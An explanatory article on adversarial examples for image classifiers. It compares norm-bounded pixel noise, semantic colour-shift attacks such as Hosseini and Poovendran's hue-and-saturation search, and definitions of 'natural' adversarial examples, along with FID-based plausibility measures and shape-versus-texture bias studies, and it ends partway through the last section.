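# Semantic adversarial examples made by colour shift and sensor noise, compared with statistically natural ones

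## What is an adversarial example, and why look beyond small pixel changes?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong although a careful person would label it correctly. In the narrower sense, the term covers only inputs that somebody built to cause such an error. Most research concerns photographs, and much of it takes a picture that the model labels correctly and adds a pattern of pixel changes too faint for people to notice, which makes the model give the picture a different label.

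Other images fool a model without any such pattern. A semantic adversary is a photograph in which someone has altered an ordinary property, such as the colour or the grain that a camera's sensor leaves, while the object stays recognisable. A statistically natural adversary is a misclassified image that could plausibly have come from the distribution of real photographs, and often did. Most papers call these "natural adversarial examples", but they define "natural" differently.

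### What an image classifier computes

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a classifier's task as predicting which of a fixed list of separate categories an input belongs to. For a photograph, the input is a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255. A neural network turns these into one score per category, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs used in many experiments. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the classifier's answer is the category with the largest number.

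Training adjusts the network's internal weights, over many labelled photographs, until the correct category tends to score highest. Success on these photographs is weak evidence of how the network will score pictures that are unlike them, or pictures that are almost identical to them.

### The norm-bounded form

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, showed in 2013 how to find adversarial examples by optimisation; by NIST's account, Szegedy's group also coined the name. Write x for the original photograph, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ, with one entry for every number in the photograph, such that

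f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. An image x + δ that meets both conditions is a norm-bounded adversary. The ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that a claim of robustness has to specify both the norm and the radius ε, and that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception.

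A common limit for ImageNet is ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so 1/255 is one step on the original scale. Each red, green and blue value can therefore change by at most four steps in either direction. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. That gives nine options per value and 729 possible colours per pixel, all close to the original.

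Tiny changes to the input can change its label because their effects add up. For small δ, a score moves by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the score's sensitivity to the i-th number (its gradient). An attacker who knows the sensitivities can move every number by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score the wrong way, which shifts it by about ε × Σ|gᵢ| in total. If each sensitivity has a size of only 0.001, the score moves by about 2.4 over 150,528 numbers, enough to multiply the odds between two categories by about 11. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.006.

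### Attacks, defences and how researchers score them

The victim model is the one the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and can compute those sensitivities directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit images and see its outputs. NIST estimates that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Alternatively, the attacker can craft an image against a surrogate model, which they control, and then show it to the victim. The attack transfers if the image fools the victim too.

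The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim model misclassifies. Many papers instead report accuracy on attacked images, where a low number means a strong attack. Detectors try to flag attacked images, so they need a different measure. A detector gives each image a suspicion score. Its AUC (the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate) is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

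Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. During training, the developer keeps generating adversarial examples against the current network and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This makes the network more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 30 ImageNet models trained this way and found an average accuracy of 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack at 4/255. Their accuracy on clean images was 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

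Robustness of this kind does not make a model categorise images as people do either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each optimised so that two of four adversarially trained classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made to separate it from another model, but the average had to be 50% because people always chose one of the two models' labels. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

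### Why researchers left the small-noise setting

Real attackers have little reason to keep their changes within a pixel limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) could find no compelling example of a real product, service or system where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. A subtle change may help the attacker by taking longer to discover, but the attack does not depend on it.

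Field evidence on phishing pages (fake websites that imitate real ones) mostly fits this picture. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published 100 evasive pages. NIST reports that these came from about 4,600 samples that a commercial image-based detector had marked as uncertain, and that their makers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample is skewed, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, a study of 451,000 real phishing sites, also found attackers removing logos or imitating harmless ones, but it found direct attacks on the detection pipeline as well.

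Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would spot the shift, but along the edge of a yellow lemon on a dark table, a red value might drop from 240 to 60, a change of 180 steps when the usual limit is four. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used this mismatch between pixel distance and perception. They made large, smooth colour changes that moved an image far from its original in pixel distance but left it looking like a photograph.

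Defences built around the pixel limit can fail badly against such changes. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tested a model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The model classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8.4% when they tried up to 1,000 colour shifts on each image to find one that fooled it. An ordinary network scored 5.7% under the same attack, so the defence improved accuracy by less than three percentage points.

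Adversarial training does give partial protection against some other kinds of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, scored models on six attacks absent from their training, including simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 roughly matches the robustness a model gets from training against the attack being tested. Models with ordinary training scored 14.0, while those adversarially trained with a limit of four steps per value scored 42.3. Past a certain point, fitting the models more closely to the one attack used in training made them less robust to the others. Raising the limit to 32 steps improved the score against pixel noise from 72.1 to 88.1, but the score on the six unfamiliar attacks dropped to 31.8.

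An obvious remedy is to train against both kinds of change at once, and so far that has worked poorly. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, tested several such joint defences on CIFAR-100, a version of the same collection with 100 categories:

| Defence | Accuracy under pixel noise | Accuracy under a colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

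TaFD, the paper's own method, first predicts the type of attack and then sends the image through a part of the network reserved for that type. It achieves a better balance, but its accuracy under noise is little more than half of RAMP's.

Xie and colleagues attribute the conflict to the fact that optimised noise varies sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas a colour change is smooth across the whole picture. A network needs low sensitivity overall to resist noise, but it needs no sensitivity at all in the directions that correspond to colour to resist colour changes. Colour carries some of the evidence for the right label (lemons are usually yellow), so a network that ignores it must rely more on the remaining evidence. In the simplest geometry, if the useful direction lies 30 degrees away from the colour directions, the minimum sensitivity doubles. The proof explains why the two aims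 conflict but not how strongly, and it covers only changes small enough for a linear approximation, while successful colour attacks are often much larger.

Classifiers also fail without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a classifier with less than perfect accuracy on stop signs will misread some signs that nobody has touched. They doubt the value of a model that resists faint noise but does worse on ordinary signs. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, note that many defences work by countering an added pattern, which an unaltered photograph does not contain. Unaltered photographs that fool one classifier also tend to fool others.

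Errors of this kind can have consequences outside the laboratory. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over events outside a Maryland high school in October 2025. An AI system that searches surveillance footage for guns allegedly mistook a bag of Doritos for a firearm, and police allegedly detained four teenagers at gunpoint, even though the alert had already been cancelled. If that account is right, the people handling the alert also failed, but the first error was the system's misclassification of an ordinary image from a school camera.

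### One lemon, four failures

A classifier might correctly label a photograph of a lemon on a dark kitchen table, then label it a teapot after an attacker adds optimised noise within the 4/255 limit. The two pictures look the same even side by side.

The attacker goes back to the original image and shifts its colours instead. A pixel of the peel with red, green and blue values of 240, 210 and 40 becomes turquoise, at 40, 240 and 210. Its red value alone has changed by 200, fifty times the limit. Anyone can see that the image shows a lemon in the wrong colour, but the classifier labels it "balloon".

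In a third version, the lemon is yellow again, but the picture has slightly more or slightly less of the grain that a camera's sensor produces, and the label changes to "golf ball". Most pixel values may have changed by only a few steps, so this image could even fall within the limit set for the first one. It differs from the first because its pattern came from the photographic process and did not have to be calculated from the classifier's sensitivities.

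The last failure involves a second photograph, which shows the same lemon on a tennis court. Nobody has edited the photograph, but the classifier labels it a tennis ball.

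## What do "semantic" and "natural" mean for adversarial examples?

Researchers would sort these four lemon pictures differently. Some definitions depend on what a person sees in the image and others on where the image came from, so the same picture can count as "semantic" in one paper and "artificial" in another.

### Competing definitions

Hosseini and Poovendran start from an image x that an attacker may change in any way. With F for the classifier and Ω for the human visual system, the changed image x* is a semantic adversarial example if

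Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

In words, the condition is that a person sees the same object in both images, but the classifier gives them different labels. It sets no limit on the size of the change and does not require a change in colour, which is the property Hosseini and Poovendran chose to alter in their experiment. It therefore covers the lemon with optimised noise as well as the turquoise one. It excludes natural-looking pictures of a different kind of object, which they point out an image generator can produce.

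They also describe ordinary photographs that a model gets wrong as adversarial examples "with zero perturbation". Their condition, read literally, rules these out, because if nobody changes the image, x* and x are identical and F must give them the same label. The description is consistent only if one compares F(x*) with the correct label instead of with F(x).

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, had already used "natural adversarial" for the reverse of the norm-bounded kind. They looked for real photographs x′ that the model already gets wrong and that a faint change η would put right:

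f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′ + η) = y,

where y is the correct label. To decide whether a change was imperceptible, they used a similarity score that aligns the two images and compares their structure, with a threshold of 0.95. (The printed condition requires a score below the threshold, which seems to be a slip, since a high score means that the images are alike.)

Nearly 73% of the training photographs that their networks misclassified met this definition. The networks classified facial attributes such as age and gender as yes or no, so any change that flipped a wrong answer corrected it. In a classifier with 1,000 categories, a change could instead produce any of 998 other wrong labels, so the figure may not apply there.

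A misclassified photograph counts as a natural adversarial image only if the model's error is narrow enough for a faint change to reverse it. Suppose a faint change can shift the gap between the scores for "tennis ball" and "lemon" by 2.4 points. The photograph of the lemon on the tennis court qualifies if "tennis ball" leads by one point but not if it leads by five, even though the photograph is just as real and the error is worse.

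Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, dropped that requirement. Their natural adversarial examples are "real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring" images on which models do badly, however large the margin of error. They built ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 such photographs, by discarding pictures that a model labelled correctly. They state that ImageNet-A comes from a distribution unlike the one ImageNet classifiers train on, so "natural" here does not mean typical.

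They apply the same name to a companion collection, ImageNet-O, which holds 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A model gave each image an ImageNet label with high confidence. No ImageNet label is correct for these images, so they test whether a model recognises when something is unfamiliar. They are not adversarial examples in the sense of inputs that a careful person would label correctly.

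Under a stricter definition, an adversarial example is "natural" only if the error comes from the capture process alone. If a fixed camera photographs a motionless object several times in constant light, the frames differ only in their noise. When a model labels one frame correctly and another wrongly, the mislabelled frame is a natural adversarial example. The lemon on the tennis court would not qualify, because its background is the more likely cause of the error.

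In *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022) sorted images into labelled groups for a study of detectors, mainly by how people had obtained the images. The artificial group contains optimised noise from three algorithms. The natural group contains ImageNet-A and a derived collection with less background clutter. The semantic group contains colour-shifted photographs and two kinds of photographs with altered noise. For NI+, the team extracted noise from a photograph and added it back, and for NI−, they subtracted it.

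Although the images in that semantic group share a label, they are made in different ways. The colour attack queries the classifier repeatedly until it makes an error, whereas the noise extraction needs only the photograph and an image filter. The paper also uses "natural" in more than one sense. Its introduction applies the word to motion blur and to random lines across a face, but the natural group includes neither.

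The four lemon pictures fall out as follows:

| Definition | Optimised noise | Turquoise lemon | Altered camera grain | Lemon on a tennis court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran: semantic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by the formula, but yes by their description |
| Rozsa and colleagues: natural | No | No | No | Only if a faint change corrects the label |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: natural | No | No | No | Yes |
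| Capture noise alone: natural | No | No | Only if the camera itself produced the difference | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues: three groups | Artificial | Semantic | Semantic | Natural |

### Looser uses of the same words

A third label, "unrestricted", overlaps with both. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any image that looks realistic to people and that the classifier gets wrong. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) drops the realism requirement and accepts any misclassified image with a recognisable subject. *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023) is stricter than either and requires the image to be drawn from P(x|y), the distribution of images in category y. A misclassified image of a turquoise lemon therefore counts under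 the 2019 definition, but it counts under the 2023 definition only if the distribution of lemon images includes turquoise ones.

Work with image generators has stretched "natural" further, to include pictures that no camera took. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) notes that some studies use "natural" and "unrestricted" interchangeably, but it reserves "natural" for pictures that a generator produces from random noise, with no reference photograph. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines natural adversarial examples as misclassified images that occur naturally and look realistic. Its own method generates an image and then adds a pixel change of limited size, computed from the classifier's gradients. That last step is essentially what Agarwal and colleagues call artificial.

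The meaning of "semantic" has also drifted. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses it for images generated from a written description, so there is no original image whose meaning could be preserved. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), the "natural adversarial scenarios" include typographic attacks, in which misleading text confuses the model. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example, and *SCOOTER* (2025) still describes discussions of unrestricted adversarial examples as imprecise. Interpreting a result about "natural" examples therefore requires knowing how the images were made.

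### Three nested sets

Collins and colleagues give the tidiest scheme. They write I_U for all the images that a classifier f accepts, I_N for the natural images among them, and O for an oracle, an imaginary person who labels every image perfectly. They then define three sets of adversarial images:

- Unconstrained: A_U = {x in I_U : f(x) ≠ O(x)}
- Constrained: A_C = {x + δ in I_U : x in I_N, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ)}
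- Natural: A_N = {x in I_N : f(x) ≠ O(x)}

An image belongs to A_U if the classifier gets it wrong. A misclassified image also belongs to A_C if it lies within a distance ε of some natural image, and to A_N if it is itself a natural image, so A_N ⊆ A_C ⊆ A_U.

Natural errors count as constrained adversarial examples. If x is the photograph of the lemon on the tennis court and the change δ is zero, the change is within ε and the classifier is still wrong, so the photograph meets every condition for A_C.

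This inclusion depends on the exact definition, and it does not show that ordinary errors and optimised noise share a cause. Song and colleagues require the classifier to label the starting image correctly, so a change of zero cannot produce an adversarial example. A misclassified photograph could enter their perturbation-based set only if a correctly labelled test image lay within ε of it.

A recoloured lemon that fools the classifier belongs to A_U. Its distance from its own original does not qualify it for A_C, since the colour shift goes far beyond the usual limit. However, the definition allows any natural image as the starting point. If somebody had painted a lemon turquoise and taken a nearly identical photograph, the recoloured picture would be close to that photograph and would belong to A_C. If the recoloured picture itself counts as a natural image, it belongs to A_N too. Whether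 it belongs to A_C or A_N therefore depends on which images are in I_N, and Collins and colleagues describe I_N only as the set of natural images.

A picture with altered grain lies in A_C if the change stays within the pixel limit, because the formula limits the size of a change, whatever its source.

Experiments also have to approximate the oracle. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid workers, who could reject it as not belonging to any category, and took the majority label. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generate images from category names, but relying on the name alone is risky. Before they removed ambiguous names such as "drake" and "black widow", an ordinary classifier agreed with the intended label on only 40% of unattacked generated images, compared with 72% afterwards. Some of the remaining disagreements may be classifier errors, but in others the generator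 may have drawn something else.

### Meaning and plausibility are separate tests

These definitions rest on two tests of an altered image. The first compares the image with its original to check whether its meaning survives, so that a person still sees the same object. The second checks whether the image is plausible as a draw from the distribution of real photographs, which requires a distribution but not the original.

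Gilmer and colleagues made a similar distinction when they listed the rules an attacker might have to follow. A "content-preserving perturbation" can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as a picture of a particular person, for example, still clearly shows that person. A "non-suspicious input" can show anything that would look like a real input to a person. The pirate in their boxing-match example has to follow the content-preserving rule.

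Starting from the yellow lemon on the kitchen table, an editor could produce a picture for every combination of answers:

| | Plausible as a real photograph | Implausible as a real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A person still sees a lemon | The lemon under tungsten light, the orange-tinted light of an old filament bulb | A blue lemon |
| A person no longer sees a lemon | A lime in place of the lemon | Random coloured static |

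The blue lemon keeps its meaning without being plausible. The lime is plausible but has lost the original meaning. Neither property implies the other.

A semantic adversary must come from the top row and a statistically natural adversary from the left-hand column, and in either case the classifier must get the image wrong. A misclassified lemon under tungsten light is both semantic and statistically natural. The lime cannot be a semantic adversary of the lemon photograph, but it can still be a statistically natural one if the classifier labels it a golf ball. Labelling it a lime would be correct, which is why Collins and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the oracle's label for the finished image.

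Whether an image passes the plausibility test depends on the distribution. An orange-tinted lemon would stand out in a shop's catalogue shot under white studio lights, but it would be ordinary among evening snapshots of kitchens. A blue lemon is improbable in either collection but would fit among advertising images. The same problem arises with ImageNet-A, where every picture is a real photograph but the collection as a whole is unlike ImageNet. Researchers who generate images often use the generator in place of the distribution, so "natural" comes to mean something like "likely to come out of this generator".

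Even with a fixed distribution, "plausible" cannot simply mean "has a high probability". Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, yet nobody would accept it as a genuine record of that coin. Similarly, a blank grey picture might have a higher probability than any real photograph under some model of images.

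An image can also have about the same probability as a typical draw and still be unrealistic. A run of 60 heads followed by 40 tails passes that test exactly but looks deliberately arranged. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) treats this type of test, weak typicality, as necessary but not sufficient. It argues that realism depends on whether the observations came from a particular distribution, and that practical measures can only approximate the answer.

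### Measuring plausibility with the Fréchet distance

The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two collections of images rather than judging single images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to score image generators. It is named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces it to his 1957 work on distances between probability distributions.

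The calculation begins by passing every image in both collections through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Just before its final layer, this network describes each image with 2,048 numbers, or features. For each collection one then computes the mean of every feature, and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the collections have means m and m_w and covariance matrices C and C_w, then

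d² = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½).

The term ‖m − m_w‖² is the squared distance between the two averages. The trace term, where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, compares how the two collections spread out around their averages. A lower score means the collections are closer, and published scores are normally d² rather than d.

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

d² = (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)²,

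where s and s_w are the standard deviations. Suppose that the feature is the warmth of an image's colours, and that the real collection consists of two photographs with values of 4 and 8. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 2. An edited collection has values of 1 and 3, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. The distance is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 2)² = 17.

The same example shows why the measure is unsuitable for a single image. If we treat the real photograph with a value of 4 as its own collection, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 0, so it scores (4 − 6)² + (0 − 2)² = 8. The real photograph with a value of 8 also scores 8, but the two together score 0. A made-up image with a value of 6 would score 4 on its own, which is better than either real photograph, merely because its value equals the average.

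This is true of distributional tests in general. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) explains that under a distributional constraint, realism is a property of the whole ensemble rather than of an individual image, yet people judge realism one image at a time. In a folder of 1,000 photographs of lemons under tungsten light, each photograph would look realistic on its own, but the folder would be a poor imitation of 1,000 random photographs. People could therefore be right to judge every photograph realistic, and the folder could still correctly fail a statistical test of realism.

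The Fréchet distance also discards much of what distinguishes one collection from another, because it treats each as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and compares only means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives an example of two different distributions with a distance of zero. In each dimension, one is a standard bell curve and the other is flat between −√3 and √3 and zero elsewhere, so both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Yet in any one dimension, about one in twelve draws from the bell curve falls outside the flat distribution's range. This matters for statistically natural adversaries, many of which are unusual photographs that would sit in the tails.

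Small collections add a further error. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* used 50,000 generated images to estimate the mean and covariance. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes a substantial bias in the usual estimate for finite samples, particularly with many features. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, this bias can differ between generators and can reverse their ranking. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per experiment. That many images can vary in at most 1,999 independent directions, fewer than the 2,048 features in the covariance estimate.

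The choice of network matters as well. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that the best generators now appear to beat real validation photographs on FID, but remain clearly worse when the comparison uses features from several different networks. An adversarial image built to disturb one classifier may also disturb Inception's features, so a large distance could partly reflect a successful attack rather than an odd-looking picture. The original validation of FID showed that the distance grows with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and foreign images, but it did not test changes of hue, so it offers little guidance on colour.

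Measurements by Collins and colleagues show how much depends on the reference collection. They compared ordinary photographs, and versions recoloured by an attack called NCF, with both the standard ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-A:

| Images | Distance to ImageNet validation set | Distance to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Photographs recoloured by NCF | 69.7 | 85.5 |

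Recolouring made the photographs less like ordinary ImageNet pictures and more like the photographs that classifiers are known to misclassify. Whether it made them less natural therefore depends on which collection is used as the standard for natural images. Even the unaltered photographs are 58.0 away from the validation set, although both contain ordinary pictures, and small samples probably account for part of that gap.

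The fall from 94.7 to 85.5 does not show which features became more alike. Collins and colleagues say that NCF and similar attacks have relatively low distances because the photographs these attacks start from were already close to ImageNet-A. Their figures do not support this explanation, since the unaltered photographs were farther from ImageNet-A than the recoloured ones.

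## How can a shift of hue and saturation make a classifier fail?

An attacker can turn the yellow lemon turquoise by changing only its hue. The attack that Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018 shifts every pixel's hue by one amount and its saturation by another, trying new amounts until the classifier makes an error.

### The HSV colour space

HSV describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value, which are easier to adjust by hand than amounts of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°. Saturation measures how far the colour is from grey, and value is a rough measure of brightness.

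Scale the red, green and blue values R, G and B to run from 0 to 1, and write M for the largest of the three and m for the smallest. Then

V = M and S = (M − m) / M,

with S = 0 for black. The formula for hue depends on which of the three is largest:

- Red: H = 60° × (G − B) / (M − m), plus 360° if the result is negative
- Green: H = 60° × (2 + (B − R) / (M − m))
- Blue: H = 60° × (4 + (R − G) / (M − m))

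The lemon's peel, at 240, 210 and 40 on the 0–255 scale, has a value of 240/255 = 0.94, a saturation of 200/240 = 0.83 and a hue of 51°. The turquoise version, at 40, 240 and 210, has the same value and saturation but a hue of 171°. The edit shifted the peel's hue by 120°, a third of the way round the colour wheel.

Greys have no hue because their largest and smallest RGB values, M and m, are equal, so a hue shift alone leaves black, white and grey areas unchanged. Raising the saturation tints the white and grey areas. Software usually gives grey pixels a hue of 0°, so a hue shift of 120° with a saturation shift of 0.2 turns white into pale green.

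### How the attack searches for a colour

Hosseini and Poovendran began with a loose requirement: find an image x* that has the same value as the original at every pixel but gets a different label. Choosing a new hue and saturation for each pixel separately would meet it, but the result would have visible noise. They therefore used one hue shift, δ_H, and one saturation shift, δ_S, for the whole picture. With hue measured from 0 to 1 instead of in degrees, the problem is to make |δ_S| as small as possible subject to

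- x*_H = (x_H + δ_H) mod 1
- x*_S = clip(x_S + δ_S, 0, 1)
- x*_V = x_V
- F(x*) ≠ F(x).

The "mod 1" wraps any hue past the end of the colour wheel back to the start, and "clip" keeps saturation between 0 and 1. The attack keeps the saturation shift small because a large one makes the picture grey or garish. It does not penalise the hue shift, so it treats a half-turn of the wheel as no worse than a barely visible change.

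The search works by trial and error, with N as the maximum number of trials:

1. On trial i, counting from zero, draw δ_H at random from the whole wheel.
2. Draw δ_S at random between −i/N and i/N.
3. Apply both shifts to every pixel and submit the picture to the classifier.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next trial, and give up after N trials.

On the first trial δ_S must be zero, so only the hue changes. For the lemon, the hue shift drawn might be 18°, which makes the fruit slightly greener, but the classifier still labels it a lemon. If the second trial draws 120°, the classifier labels the image "balloon" and the search ends. Stopping at the first success favours small saturation shifts but does not guarantee the smallest possible one. With N = 1,000, the saturation shift cannot reach 0.1 within the first 100 trials.

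In this black-box attack, the attacker needs the predicted label for each submitted picture, but no scores, gradients or knowledge of the network's design. The attacker searches for two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation, whereas a noise pattern for a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The search may take up to 1,000 queries for a single photograph, so a service could make the attack harder by limiting queries.

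The stopping rule compares the new label with the classifier's first answer rather than the correct label. If the classifier mislabels the original photograph, the search can therefore stop at a colour for which the classifier's label is correct.

### The results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran ran the search with N = 1,000 on three networks. The first was VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, which scans the picture with small learned filters. The second was the noise-resistant model from Madry's group. The third was a VGG16 that they trained on original photographs and randomly colour-shifted copies.

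| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the colour-shift attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Madry and colleagues' model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted copies | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The small differences between the low scores mean little. VGG16 misclassified 6.4% of the photographs before any attack, and the paper does not state whether the search ran on those too. If it did, some of the remaining 5.7% could be photographs that VGG16 misclassified at first and classified correctly after the colour change.

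A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images, so most of the attack's success came from repeated trials. If only 1% of hues fool the network on a particular photograph, one trial will almost certainly fail, but the chance that 1,000 trials all fail is about 0.004%.

Accuracy falls far less when it is averaged over hue shifts. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, trained a different convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on hue shifts from −180° to 180°. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and averaged 85.3% across the shifts. The two experiments are compatible because a typical recolouring does little damage, but nearly every photograph has some recolouring that fools the network, which an attacker can find by trying enough of them.

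Hosseini and Poovendran also tried a harder version of the attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. It succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on images that VGG16 had classified correctly, so the attacker could produce about three of the nine wrong labels for an average photograph.

These 2018 results are for tiny images in ten categories, and the low resolution probably matters. A frog a few dozen pixels across has little visible texture or fine outline, so colour is a larger part of the evidence.

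### Value is not perceived brightness

Hosseini and Poovendran kept value fixed because they treated it as carrying the object's structure, separate from its colour. HSV does not fully separate the two. Pure yellow, (1, 1, 0) in RGB, has a hue of 60°. Shifting the hue by half the colour wheel, to 240°, gives pure blue, (0, 0, 1). Both colours have a value of 1, because value is the largest of the three numbers, but blue looks much darker.

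Relative luminance captures the difference by weighting each channel according to the eye's sensitivity:

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.

Pure yellow has a luminance of about 0.93 and pure blue about 0.07, so shifting the hue from yellow to blue removes more than nine tenths of the luminance while the HSV value stays the same. The formula applies to light intensities, so for colours between the extremes one first has to undo the encoding that image files use.

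How much a hue shift changes luminance depends on the starting and ending colours. The lemon's peel has a luminance of about 0.65, and turning it turquoise raises this only to 0.67. Shifting the hue by another third of a turn makes the peel purple (RGB 210, 40, 240) and lowers its luminance to about 0.22.

A hue shift can change the pattern of light and dark as well as the colours. A yellow disc on a blue background becomes a blue disc on a yellow background, so what was light is now dark, much as in a photographic negative. In earlier work, Hosseini and Poovendran showed that convolutional networks do badly on negatives. A change in saturation can instead make the disc disappear, because setting saturation to zero in HSV turns pure yellow and pure blue into the same white.

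Some of the attack's successes may therefore come from altered contrast, even though it is meant to change only colour. One could check this by rotating the hue at constant lightness in CIELAB, a colour space built to follow human perception more closely. Hosseini and Poovendran did not run that comparison.

### Shape, texture or colour?

The attack was based on shape bias, people's tendency to name a new object by its shape more than by its other properties. A recoloured frog still has the shape of a frog, so people should recognise it. Hosseini and Poovendran expected a good classifier to do the same, and cited research that had found shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet. But shape bias explains only why people still recognise the object, because the attack should have failed if networks relied on shape as much as people do.

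*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) gave evidence for the opposite view. It used image pairs to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9% and did not have a cat among its top three answers, while people mostly classified the pictures by shape. A network that identifies surfaces has less other information to use when the surface changes colour.

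Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the "texture" in those pictures also carried colour and fragments of shape, and that it covered the background as well as the object. A classifier that answered "elephant" could therefore have been responding partly to the elephant's colour.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They took 800 photographs in 16 broad categories and either smoothed away the texture, cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, or converted it to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

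| | Texture smoothed | Pieces shuffled | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 63.6% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

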